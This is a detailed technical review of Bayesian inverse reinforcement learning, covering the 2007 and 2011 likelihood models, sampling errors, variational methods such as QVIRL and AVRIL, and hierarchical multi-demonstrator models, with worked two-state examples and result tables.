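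Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis describe the 2010 method as a softmax over weighted features of the current state and action, which leaves out the part that looks ahead. They also argue that maximum entropy methods will almost certainly perform about as well as the demonstrator. That is true of the policy fitted to match the demonstrator, but an observer can also compute the optimal policy for the fitted reward function. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey did this with five flawed demonstrations of a simulated helicopter hovering. With the kind of reward function they used, the resulting controller is never worse than the demonstrations by the original standard, and was often better.

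### The likelihood of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the whole range of possible answers. They assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward, follows a policy that does not change over time, and may make mistakes. The reward depends only on the state. They give each observed pair of state and action a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value, and multiply these to obtain

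P(D | R) = exp(η × (Q(s₁, a₁) + … + Q(sₙ, aₙ))) / Z

where η stands for what they call their confidence in the expert. From the resulting posterior they usually report the mean reward function.

They describe Z only as "the appropriate normalizing constant". The formula for a single observation uses Zᵢ, indexed by observation, which suggests a sum over the actions available in that state. But they also call the formula the likelihood of the state and action together, which suggests a sum over all pairs of states and actions. Both sums depend on the reward function, but when they apply Bayes' rule, they include Z in one overall constant and remark that this constant does not matter because their sampling algorithm needs only ratios. They also leave Z out of the proof that the algorithm converges quickly.

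*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, a 2023 paper on robots that learn from people, proves that an observer can ignore the normaliser if it is the same for every reward function. In the two-state world with η = 2, the normaliser (the sum over actions, multiplied over the three observations) is about 56,000 under "likes B" but 8 under "indifferent".

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis read the 2007 likelihood as the bare exponential, and call it an "ad hoc" choice and probably the weakest point of the approach. They also used the bare exponential when they implemented the method in their own tests. In a footnote, they say a maximum entropy argument might justify the choice, and attribute this suggestion to the 2007 paper. But that paper uses maximum entropy only to justify the reward prior. It justifies the likelihood on the grounds that it satisfies the assumptions about the expert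 and is easy to work with.

### What the normaliser changes

The example shows how much the missing normaliser matters. The demonstrator switched in A and then stayed in B twice. The Q-values of these actions add up to 5 under "likes B", 2.5 under "likes A" and 0 under "indifferent". With η = 2, the unnormalised exponentials are e¹⁰, e⁵ and 1, so "likes A" comes out 148 times as probable as "indifferent", even though all three choices would have been mistakes for an agent that likes A.

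Adding 1 to every reward of the indifferent agent leaves its behaviour unchanged, since it is still indifferent, but raises each of its Q-values by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The sum over the three observations rises by 6, and the agent's weight grows by a factor of e¹², or about 163,000. "Indifferent" is now the most probable hypothesis by a wide margin. In general, raising a reward never lowers a Q-value. With a uniform prior between two limits, the bare exponential is therefore largest when every state has the maximum reward, whatever the demonstrator did.

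Normalising over the actions in each state removes the problem and gives the softmax formula. The increase of 2 multiplies both the exponential of the chosen action and every term of the sum in the denominator by e⁴, so the factor cancels.

Normalising over all pairs of states and actions also cancels the constant, but it treats the demonstrator's presence in a state as evidence. Suppose the observer places the demonstrator in B, and the demonstrator switches at once. An agent that likes A would be more likely to do this, and softmax choice favours "likes A" by 2.7 to 1. Normalising over all pairs instead favours "likes B" by the same odds, because even the worse action in B has a higher Q-value under "likes B" than the better action in B has under "likes A". The table gives the posteriors for the original record, with η = 2 and equal priors.

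| Normaliser | Rewards of the indifferent agent | Likes B | Likes A | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| None | 1 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.88 |
| Actions in each state | 0 or 1 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| All states and actions | 0 or 1 | 0.69 | 0.005 | 0.30 |

Where an agent spends its time depends on what it values, but the exponential of the Q-value predicts this poorly. An agent that likes B and chooses with η = 2 spends 73 percent of its steps in B in the long run, whereas the sum over all state-action pairs implies 88 percent. The record also contains the actions that took the demonstrator to B, so the observer learns nothing more from its arrival there. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, write the 2007 likelihood as a joint probability of state and action, but replace it with an estimate based on data from other agents whose reward functions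 are known. With such data, the states an agent visits can be legitimate evidence.

Most later researchers normalise over actions. Choi and Kim do so when they describe the 2007 method, and so does *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). This correction answers most of the complaint that the likelihood is ad hoc, but Ramachandran and Amir still assume its exponential form instead of deriving it from an account of how the expert chooses. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also assume the softmax choice model in their own tests.

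### Is it a generalisation?

If we normalise over actions, the 2007 model is a special case of the 2011 one. The reward prior ξ is the same, and for each reward function, ψ puts all its weight on a single policy, the softmax policy with a fixed η. The average over policies in Lemma 1 then has only one term, the product of the softmax probabilities.

Without that normaliser, no choice of ψ reproduces the 2007 likelihood. In Lemma 1, the probabilities of the actions available in B must add up to 1 under every reward function. If we normalise over all pairs, they add up to 0.88 under "likes B" and 0.12 under "likes A". Changing the reward prior would not fix this, because the discrepancy depends on which states the demonstrator visited. So Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis are right that their framework generalises one version of the 2007 model, but their criticism largely applies to a different version,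 which the framework does not include.

The separate choice model is the most important addition. Ramachandran and Amir deliberately leave open how the expert arrives at a policy, but then commit to one likelihood. Writing ψ out separately lets an analyst replace softmax with another model of choice and keep the reward prior. The prior on η is a smaller addition. Ramachandran and Amir note that the probabilities should also depend on an unknown η, but treat it as fixed for simplicity.

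With softmax choice, a posterior over the reward function and η already implies a posterior over policies. An observer with the 2007 model and η = 2 can also predict that the demonstrator will next stay in B with probability 0.66, by averaging over the three hypotheses. A posterior over policies adds information when ψ allows several policies for the same reward function and η, as in Laidlaw and Dragan's model of the commuter.

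Other parts of the formulation were already in the 2007 paper, including the posterior over rewards and the allowance for mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on imperfect agents, which had stopped learning early or looked only a limited number of steps ahead. It recovered these agents' rewards much better than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. Softmax choice also predates 2011. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists uses of it from 2007 and 2009.

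Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis say that the earlier approach has no structured prior on rewards and policies. This is fair for policies, but Ramachandran and Amir proposed a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states. In simulated adventure games, that prior gave more accurate reward estimates than priors that treat each state separately. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat each state separately in their tests and leave priors that link neighbouring states to future work.

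Choi and Kim proposed a different generalisation in the same year. They exponentiate a score for how well a reward function fits the behaviour, multiply the result by a prior, and look for the most probable reward function. With suitable scores, this reproduces Ng and Russell's algorithm for trajectories, Syed and Schapire's method and the maximum entropy method of 2008. It covers more methods than the 2011 framework is claimed to cover, but a score need not come from any model of how the demonstrator chooses, so the resulting probabilities are hard to interpret.

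They prefer the most probable reward function because the posterior mean can contradict the demonstration. In their example, five states form a chain with a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right. One action moves right but fails 40 percent of the time, and the other always returns the agent to the left end. The demonstrator always chooses to move right. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, an agent that maximised the posterior mean reward would choose to stay at the left end, because the mean averages over many reward functions that do not fit the behaviour. The most probable reward function gives the correct policy.

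## How is the posterior computed, and did it recover preferences in tests?

In the two-state world, the observer can compute the posterior by hand because there are only three reward functions to compare. In a world with ten states and four actions, a reward function has 40 numbers, and even if each could take only ten values, there would be 10⁴⁰ candidates. The denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over all of them, and the observer has to solve a planning problem for each one to get its Q-values. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis therefore approximate the posterior by sampling. Their program moves between candidates so that, in the long run, the share of time it spends on each one equals that candidate's posterior probability.

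### Metropolis-Hastings sampling

Each sample x is a pair of a reward function R and an inverse temperature η, which together determine a softmax policy. At every step the sampler draws a proposal x′ from a distribution with density g. It moves to x′ with probability min(1, A) and otherwise stays where it is for another step, where

A = [f(x′) / g(x′)] / [f(x) / g(x)]

and f is the posterior density. Dividing by g corrects for the fact that the sampler proposes some candidates more often than others.

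Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis draw their proposals from the prior, so g(x) = ξ(R) × p(η), where p is the prior density of η. By Bayes' rule,

f(x) = P(D | x) × ξ(R) × p(η) / P(D)

The prior cancels in f(x)/g(x), which leaves P(D | x)/P(D). The intractable sum P(D) then cancels between the numerator and the denominator of A, so that

A = P(D | x′) / P(D | x)

The sampler only has to compare how probable the recorded behaviour is under each of the two candidates. The prior cancels out of this comparison but still influences the result through the proposals. The transition probabilities also cancel, as in Lemma 1.

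In the two-state world with η fixed at 2, the record has probability 0.391 under "likes B", 0.019 under "likes A" and 0.125 under "indifferent". A sampler at "indifferent" always accepts a proposal to move to "likes B". From "likes B" it accepts a move to "indifferent" with probability 0.125/0.391 = 0.32, and a move to "likes A" with probability 0.05. In the long run, moves between any two hypotheses are equally frequent in each direction, so the sampler spends 0.32 times as long at "indifferent" as at "likes B". This matches the ratio of their posteriors, 0.23 to 0.73.

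Drawing proposals from the prior is simple but becomes inefficient when the data are informative. Suppose the data confine each of 20 rewards to the upper half of its range. Only about one draw in a million from the prior would meet all 20 conditions, so a run of 10,000 steps would probably never find such a reward function.

### An error in the printed algorithm

The derivation above follows the text of the 2011 paper, but the algorithm printed beside it is different. It gives each candidate the weight

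P(D | x) / [ξ(R) × p(η)]

and accepts a proposal according to the ratio of the two weights. The general formula does call for dividing by the proposal density, but only after multiplying the likelihood by the prior. The printed line divides without having multiplied.

The proposals still come from the prior, so the extra division cancels the prior's influence. The sampler's long-run distribution is then proportional to P(D | x) alone, as if every value of R and η had been equally plausible beforehand.

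This made no difference for the rewards in the 2011 tests, because their prior was flat. But the prior on η had density exp(−η), so the printed rule multiplies each weight by exp(η). If two candidates fit the record equally well, one with η = 5 gets 55 times the weight of one with η = 1.

A flat prior over all positive numbers also has no finite total. Under "likes B", the probability of the record approaches 1 as η grows, so the sampler never reaches a stable distribution. In the two-state world, its estimates would drift slowly towards 0.89 for "likes B", 0.11 for "indifferent" and zero for "likes A". These are the posterior probabilities for an observer who assumes the demonstrator never makes mistakes. The distortion is smaller with a long record from an unreliable demonstrator, because the mistakes rule out large values of η.

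The slip may be confined to the printed algorithm. The paper doesn't settle which version produced its results.

### Sampling the received rewards as well

For the reward-augmented model, in which the received rewards are also unknown, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis use a Gibbs sampler. It updates some unknowns while holding the others fixed and then swaps them, alternating between two steps:

1. Given an imagined sequence of rewards, it updates the reward prior on that sequence and draws a proposed reward function from the result. It also draws a proposed η, then accepts or rejects the pair by comparing likelihoods as before.
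2. Given the current reward function, it imagines a new sequence of rewards for the recorded states and actions.

Each reward in the tests is either 1 or 0, so the update in the first step only requires counting. Suppose the record shows an action taken 100 times in some state, and the sampler has drawn a reward of 1 for 60 of them. With a flat prior, the next proposal for the probability of a reward of 1 comes from a Beta distribution with parameters 61 and 41, which has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

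For frequent actions, the sampler moves in small steps around its last value. Small steps are accepted more often, but the sampler needs many of them to cross the range of plausible values. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis thought the Gibbs sampler might do better than Metropolis-Hastings with arbitrary proposals. The printed version contains the same unnecessary division by the prior.

### Acting on the posterior mean

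Once the observer has a set of sampled reward functions, it can average them and compute the best policy for the average. If the transition function is known, this policy has the highest expected return under the posterior. The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards,

V(π, R) = Σ N(s, a) × R(s, a)

where N(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted. N depends on the policy, the starting state and the transition function, but not on the reward function. Averaging V over reward functions with the policy held fixed is therefore the same as averaging the rewards first:

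Σ P(R | D) × V(π, R) = V(π, R̄)

where R̄ is the posterior mean reward. The policy that maximises the right-hand side also maximises the left. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same fact, and they point out that with enough knowledge such a policy can earn more than the expert, who sometimes takes worse actions.

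In the two-state world with η = 2, the mean reward is 0.73 for a step begun in B and 0.04 for one begun in A. The observer's policy, the best one for these rewards, always heads for B. If the demonstrator does like B, it heads there only 73 percent of the time, and its policy is worth 1.73 starting from B and 0.73 starting from A. The observer's policy then achieves the best possible values, 2 and 1, so the demonstrator's total loss is 0.54. The observer cannot be sure that the demonstrator likes B, but averaged over the posterior, the observer's policy still has a higher total value over the two starting states, 2.23 against 1.85 for the demonstrator's.

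The argument depends on the scale of the rewards. An agent that gets 100 for each step in A and chooses with η = 0.02 behaves exactly like one that gets 1 and chooses with η = 2. If we give "likes A" the larger reward and smaller η, its posterior probability is still 0.04, but the mean reward in A rises to 3.6 and the observer heads for A. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis avoid extreme cases by keeping all expected rewards between 0 and 1, which assumes a limit on how strongly an agent can care about anything.

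Maximising the average also ignores risk. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a small grid in which the observer knows the reward of every square except one. A shortcut to the goal crosses that square, and the single demonstration doesn't show whether it is safe. Under the posterior mean, the shortcut is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. If the observer values each reward at its mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut is worth 2.7 and the observer takes the detour.

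### The tests of 2011

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested their samplers in two kinds of simulated environment, random ones and mazes. The random environments had four actions, each of which could lead to about a quarter of the states, with randomly chosen probabilities. The mazes were grids with randomly placed walls, where a move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random adjacent square. They drew the reward probabilities at random in both kinds.

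The demonstrators followed softmax policies based on the optimal Q-values. Every method received the same recorded trajectory, and each result is an average over 100 randomly generated environments. The samplers ran for 10,000 steps, and the researchers discarded the first 2,000 to reduce the influence of the starting point.

The tests measured how much value a policy loses compared with the optimal one, using the demonstrator's true rewards and summing over all states. By this measure, the demonstrator in the two-state world loses 0.54. The tests compared the samplers with the demonstrator itself and with three earlier methods: Ng and Russell's linear program, Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic algorithm, and a version of Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method.

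The Metropolis-Hastings sampler outperformed the demonstrator in every setting, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. The Gibbs sampler usually fell between its performance and the demonstrator's, but did not consistently beat the demonstrator. Among the earlier methods, the game-theoretic algorithm closely matched the demonstrator but never did better. The other two did not improve on the demonstrator on average and were often much worse. Longer demonstrations helped both samplers considerably and the earlier methods less. The number of states made little difference to the ranking.

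The gap between the two samplers is odd because the basic and augmented models have the same posterior over reward functions, so both samplers would have led to the same policies if they had converged. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report that 10,000 steps were enough for both and suggest that estimating the reward sequence caused the difference. If so, estimating it must have slowed the Gibbs sampler's convergence, which means that 10,000 steps were not enough.

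The demonstrators followed the choice model that the samplers assumed, with only η left to infer, whereas the linear program assumes an optimal demonstrator. These results show that the samplers work when their assumptions hold, but they are little evidence about agents that choose in some other way. Two of the three rival methods were also handicapped. The features given to the game-theoretic algorithm left it no room to improve on the demonstrator. The tested version of the 2007 method lacked the normaliser, which seems a likelier cause of its failure than the "very restrictive prior" that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis blame.

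An observer with enough data could also outperform a softmax demonstrator without inferring any rewards. Such a demonstrator takes the best action in each state more often than any other, so the observer could copy its most frequent action in each state. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did not include this baseline. The samplers' advantage should be mainly in states the demonstrator seldom visits, where there is little to copy but the inferred rewards still give some guidance.

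The paper's reviewers worried that the loss measure might be biased. It counts every state equally, including states the agent would hardly ever reach, and weighting the states differently could change the ranking. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis replied that they had checked the results and found the Metropolis-Hastings policies "strictly dominating". If that means they were at least as good in every state, no choice of weights could reverse the ranking, but the paper's reply gives no state-by-state figures.

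The tests measured the quality of policies, although the abstract says that preferences "can be determined accurately". A poor estimate of the rewards can still produce a good policy, as long as it identifies the best action in most states.

### Working backwards from Q-values

The main cost of these samplers is planning. Every proposed reward function requires a new set of Q-values, and a run needs thousands of proposals. In 2024 Bajgar and colleagues published a method called ValueWalk that avoids this by proposing Q-values and computing the rewards from them. Rearranging the equation for Q-values gives

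R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

In the two-state world, under "likes B", the reward for staying in B is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the reward for staying in A is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Computing each reward from the Q-values takes one subtraction, whereas computing the Q-values from the rewards requires solving for all the states together. The sampler computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards, with a correction for the change of variables.

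The calculation is also simple enough to differentiate, so the sampler can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to find proposals that are far from the current sample but still probable. Simpler samplers jump at random, so they mostly reject large jumps and get nearly identical samples from small ones.

Bajgar and colleagues compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk, the sampler from the 2007 paper, and with a version of PolicyWalk that also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table shows the computing time in seconds per effective sample. An effective sample gives as much information as one independent draw from the posterior.

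| Sampler | Grid of 9 states | Grid of 36 states | Grid of 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.4 |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246 |

On the smallest grid, statistical tests found no difference between the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk, so the speed did not reduce accuracy. Most of the posterior lay near the true rewards, except at the goal, which ended the episode and had a reward of 10. The data were also compatible with a slightly negative reward there, because an agent may head for the goal just to escape worse squares.

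ValueWalk can also handle continuous states, which earlier samplers could not. On three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft, it reached expert level with fewer demonstrations than the faster methods it was compared with. But it took 2 to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL, a 2021 method by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar, took 1 to 5 minutes.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also use gradients to sample, and they checked the inferred preferences directly. In their simulations, each agent has its own rewards and puts some positive or negative weight on the others' rewards. In random three-player games with 512 states, the error in the inferred weights was 0.04 for a method based on softmax choice and 0.024 for one that infers policies first, compared with 1 for random guessing.

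They also tested the policy-first method in a simplified cooking game with three chefs, two of whom worked at a time. The error in the inferred rewards was 0.016 when the observer saw all three pairs, and 0.225 when the same number of demonstrations came from a single pair. The algorithm was the same both times, so the difference came from what the observer had seen. These agents also chose their actions using a version of softmax.

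### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst picks a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters to bring the distribution as close as possible to the posterior. This is usually much faster than sampling, but the approximation can be no closer to the posterior than the best distribution in the family.

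AVRIL uses one neural network to estimate a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and another to produce a single estimate of the Q-values. A penalty keeps the rewards and Q-values roughly consistent. According to Bajgar and colleagues, the single estimate is a serious flaw because treating the Q-values as known nearly determines the rewards, so the method reports far too little uncertainty about them.

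In August 2026 they published an alternative, Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL). Its neural network takes a state and an action and produces a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a short list of numbers that describes the pair. Pairs with similar descriptions get strongly correlated Q-values. These correlations matter because adding the same amount to all the Q-values in a state doesn't change the agent's choices, so behaviour can reveal the differences between Q-values quite precisely while leaving their overall level uncertain. A model with independent errors could not represent this.

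QVIRL derives the distribution over rewards using the same subtraction as ValueWalk. The maximum of several Gaussian Q-values is not itself Gaussian, so QVIRL uses a 1961 approximation that combines the Q-values two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. A further approximation gives the softmax probability of each action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values. Training then makes the demonstrated actions more probable while penalising reward distributions that differ from the prior.

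Bajgar and colleagues tested the method on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with only five demonstrations of at most five steps each. They used ValueWalk's samples as the reference for the true posterior, so the distance from the reference in the table measures how far the method's reward distributions are from ValueWalk's. Returns are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the optimal one gets 100.

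| Method | Distance from the reference | True reward inside the 90% interval | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | 89% of states | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 0.49 | 90% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 1.70 | 52% | −22.2 |

QVIRL's intervals contained the true reward about as often as they should, while AVRIL's missed it in almost half of the states. AVRIL's policies were worse than random. Even ValueWalk, with a nearly exact posterior, fell about 25 points short of the optimum. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, so most of QVIRL's shortfall probably came from missing data, and only 5 points from its approximations.

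The good coverage shows that the computation was accurate. It is weaker evidence for the assumptions, because the researchers drew the rewards from the observer's own prior and generated the demonstrations by softmax with the η the observer assumed. Unlike the 2011 samplers, QVIRL does not infer η, which Bajgar and colleagues leave to future work.

QVIRL's main advantage is that it scales to larger problems. It reached expert level in the spacecraft task and in a highway-driving simulation with fewer demonstrations than competing methods, and the runs took 2 to 15 minutes on a single processor core. It is also the first Bayesian method shown to learn from raw screen images. With 20 demonstrations of each of two Atari games, it scored 19.7 in *Pong* and 701 in *Space Invaders*. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740, but QVIRL predicted the expert's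 held-out actions much better in both games. The Atari games had no reference posterior, so the evidence that QVIRL's reward estimates are sound comes from the small grids.

### Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

A good estimate of uncertainty lets the observer choose what to observe next. In the active-learning tests of the 2026 paper, the observer picked a starting state and the expert demonstrated from there. One selection rule, which Bajgar and colleagues proposed in 2025, picks the state from which a demonstration should give the most information about the reward function. Another, from 2018, picks the state where the observer's current policy risks the largest loss.

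On the random grids, the observer could ask for up to 30 demonstrations of five steps each. With the first rule, QVIRL learned almost as quickly as ValueWalk. AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests, probably because its uncertainty estimates hardly changed with new data, so it kept choosing uninformative states.

In the spacecraft task, QVIRL started with one full demonstration, then repeatedly chose one of 100 candidate states and received ten steps from the expert each time. Both rules for choosing states did substantially better than random choice. Samplers would have been impractical here because the observer has to recompute the posterior after every request.

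### One posterior from several kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends AVRIL to learn from comparisons between two trajectories, ratings and emergency stops as well as demonstrations. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood. For example, the probability that a supervisor stops the agent grows with the value the agent has lost through its actions so far. The method adds the logarithms of these likelihoods, so nobody has to decide by hand how much a rating should count relative to a demonstration.

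On small grids, the method took about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 for a sampler, and performed as well or better. All the feedback was simulated. In one grid with a trap, a single demonstration led to a return of 46.5 on a scale where 100 is about optimal, and adding the other three kinds of feedback raised the return to 95.3. In the spacecraft task, however, demonstrations alone did better than the full mixture. When the researchers fixed the total amount of feedback, a single informative kind often beat a mixture on the grids, so part of the benefit of combining feedback came from having more data.

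Baur and colleagues also compared the inferred rewards with the true ones, using a distance between 0 and 1 that ignores certain differences that don't affect which policies are optimal. On a grid with a cliff, the full mixture of feedback led to a return of 100, but the distance between the inferred and true rewards was still 0.48. An observer can therefore act perfectly for an agent in one environment while being wrong about much of what the agent values.

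## Can one assume less about how the agent chooses, and learn from several agents at once?

The original model of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis has a single demonstrator who chooses by softmax. In their companion paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf extend it to several demonstrators who want different things. They also propose a prior on how far a demonstrator falls short of the best it could do, as an alternative to softmax. That paper writes ψ for distributions over rewards and ξ for distributions over policies, but the formulas below keep ξ for rewards.

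### What demonstrators have in common

When several people each give a demonstration, an observer could analyse every record separately, and so learn nothing about one person from the others. The observer could also pool the records and look for one reward function, but it will fit nobody well if the people want different things. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a hierarchical model instead. Each demonstrator has its own reward function, and all of these come from a shared distribution ξ. The observer doesn't know ξ, so it starts with a prior over possible distributions, known as a hyperprior and written h here. After M demonstrations, the posterior P(ξ | D₁, …, D_M) is proportional to

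h(ξ) × [Σ ξ(R) × L₁(R)] × … × [Σ ξ(R) × L_M(R)]

where L₁(R) is the probability of the first demonstrator's choices if its reward function is R, as in Lemma 1, and so on for the others.

Suppose the observer of the two-state world considers two populations equally likely. In one, 80 percent of agents like B, 10 percent like A and 10 percent are indifferent. In the other, the shares for A and B are swapped. Three demonstrators each switch in A and then stay in B twice. With η = 2, each record is 4.9 times as probable in the population that mostly likes B, so after all three records the observer should consider that population 116 times as probable as the other.

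A fourth demonstrator starts in B and immediately switches. Without the other three, the observer would give "likes A" a probability of 0.66 and "likes B" 0.24. After seeing them, it gives "likes A" 0.23 and "likes B" 0.63, and treats the switch as a probable mistake. This inference is sensible if the fourth agent comes from the same population, but it means that an agent with unusual values has to provide more evidence of them than a typical agent does.

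Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's shared distribution is a Dirichlet, which divides a total reward of 1 among the states. Its parameters determine whether a few states get most of the reward or all get similar shares, and the observer learns these parameters from the demonstrations.

Because the total is fixed, the observer can no longer explain the same behaviour by doubling every reward and halving the inverse temperature η. But fixing the total only partly separates the rewards from η, since behaviour depends on the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0 and 1 with η = 1.2 produce the same policy as rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 with η = 2, and both pairs add up to 1.

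### Tests with several reward functions

One test used a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. In the standard version, described in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012), each action has the other's effect with probability 0.2. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf drew different rewards for each task and kept the total number of demonstrations at ten. The hierarchical model's advantage over imitating the demonstrators grew as the number of tasks rose from one to ten.

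They also used random environments like those of the original tests, with 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration per task. The demonstrators were softmax agents with η between 2 and 8. Although the original sampler assumed a single reward function for all the tasks, it still led to better policies than the demonstrators' own, and the hierarchical model led to clearly better ones still. As the number of tasks grew, the hierarchical model improved and the original sampler slowly got worse.

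Unlike the original, the hierarchical model lets rewards vary between tasks and learns how they vary. The comparison did not include an observer who analysed each record separately, so it does not show how much the learning contributes. The rewards also came from the same kind of hierarchy that the model assumed.

Some populations consist of distinct types of agent. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, model these types with a Dirichlet process, a prior that leaves the number of types open. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) built on that work in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. Their sampler assigns each trajectory to an existing type or a new one. Among existing types, it favours large ones whose reward function fits the trajectory well.

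They tested it on a grid of 100 squares with coloured objects. Ten of the 20 trajectories came from agents that sought red and avoided blue, and the other ten from agents with the opposite tastes. The sampler sorted all 20 correctly after 500 rounds, but in a separate run with the same settings it still had three groups instead of two after 300 rounds.

With a third type of agent, which liked black and avoided green, the method found the right number of groups but scored only 0.58 for the sorting, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the agents that liked blue merely avoided red, and their paths overlapped with those of the agents that liked black. A second grid had all three colours, but the paths still overlapped and the score was 0.48.

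Even perfect sorting doesn't guarantee that the inferred rewards are right. In the test with two types, the true reward weights and the nearest inferred ones, scaled to length 1, were on average 1.36 apart, almost as far as two perpendicular vectors of that length (1.41). This is hard to reconcile with Katupilla and Lakshminath's statement that the sampler recovered the relevant weights accurately.

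### A prior on the shortfall

The alternative to assuming softmax choice is to first estimate the demonstrator's policy from its actions, without considering rewards, and then infer which reward functions would make that policy nearly optimal.

The shortfall of a policy π under a reward function R is the value it loses compared with optimal behaviour, measured in the state where it loses most:

ℓ(π, R) = max [V*(s) − V(s)]

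V*(s) is the total discounted reward expected from state s under the best policy, V(s) is the same under π, and the maximum runs over all states. The observer has a prior β over a limit ε on the shortfall. For a given ε, it considers only the reward functions under which the policy falls short by less than ε, and divides its belief among them in proportion to fixed weights λ(R):

P(R | ε, π) = λ(R) / Σ λ(R′) if ℓ(π, R) < ε, and 0 otherwise

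The sum runs over all reward functions R′ with ℓ(π, R′) < ε. The observer then averages over the possible limits, and over the policies that the record leaves plausible:

P(R | π) = ∫ P(R | ε, π) × β(ε) dε

P(R | D) = Σ P(R | π) × P(π | D)

Suppose the observer of the two-state world has seen enough to be sure that the policy is "switch in A, stay in B". This policy is optimal under both "likes B" and "indifferent", so its shortfall is 0 for both. Under "likes A", an agent in A gets 1 for the current step and nothing after it leaves, whereas staying would be worth 2. An agent in B gets nothing by staying, whereas switching would be worth 1. The shortfall is therefore 1 in both states.

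Let β be an exponential distribution with rate 3 and density 3 × exp(−3ε). The limit is then below 1 with probability 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 0.95, in which case "likes B" and "indifferent" each get half of the belief. With the remaining probability, 0.05, all three hypotheses qualify and get a third each. In total, "likes B" and "indifferent" each get 0.95/2 + 0.05/3 ≈ 0.49, and "likes A" gets 0.05/3 ≈ 0.02.

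"Indifferent" ties with "likes B" because no policy falls short for an agent that values everything equally. Under softmax, "indifferent" becomes less probable relative to "likes B" with each good choice, since an indifferent agent would have chosen otherwise half the time. The shortfall prior does not depend on how likely an indifferent agent would be to follow this policy, so more evidence of the same policy cannot break the tie.

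The result is worse if the demonstrator makes mistakes. For example, an agent that likes B and chooses by softmax with η = 2 picks the better action 73 percent of the time. Its policy has a shortfall of 0.27 under "likes B", 0.73 under "likes A" and still 0 under "indifferent". The table shows what the observer would conclude after unlimited data.

| Demonstrator's policy | Likes B | Likes A | Indifferent |
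|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better action | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Takes the better action 73 percent of the time | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

An observer who assumed softmax would become certain of "likes B" in both cases. A Dirichlet prior rarely produces exactly equal rewards, so the tie would not be exact in practice. But halving the differences between rewards halves every shortfall, so the method still favours nearly flat reward functions.

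### How many samples it takes

To estimate the posterior, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf draw K policies from P(π | D) and compute each policy's shortfall under every candidate reward function. P(R | ε, π) changes only when ε passes one of these shortfalls, so the integral over ε becomes a finite sum. They then average P(R | π) over the K policies, although the printed formula omits the division by K.

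Their Theorem 1 applies to a finite set of reward functions with values between 0 and 1. It limits the expected error in the estimated values, taken in the state where the error is largest, to at most

(2 + ½ × √ln K) / ((1 − γ) × √K)

With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 policies, this is 0.70, on a scale where values can reach 20. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many samples.

The proof has a gap because it bounds the error in each state separately, then uses the result as a bound on the largest error over all states. The standard repair replaces ln K with ln K + 2 ln S, where S is the number of states. For five states, this raises the bound only to 0.75. Even the repaired theorem covers only sampling error, so it does not guarantee that the posterior favours the demonstrator's real reward function.

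Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared the shortfall prior with the softmax model and an imitator on a five-state chain with a reward of 0.2 at the start, 1 at the end and 0 in between. The imitator had enough data to do rather well, but the shortfall method was consistently better. The softmax method improved only slowly as the number of samples grew.

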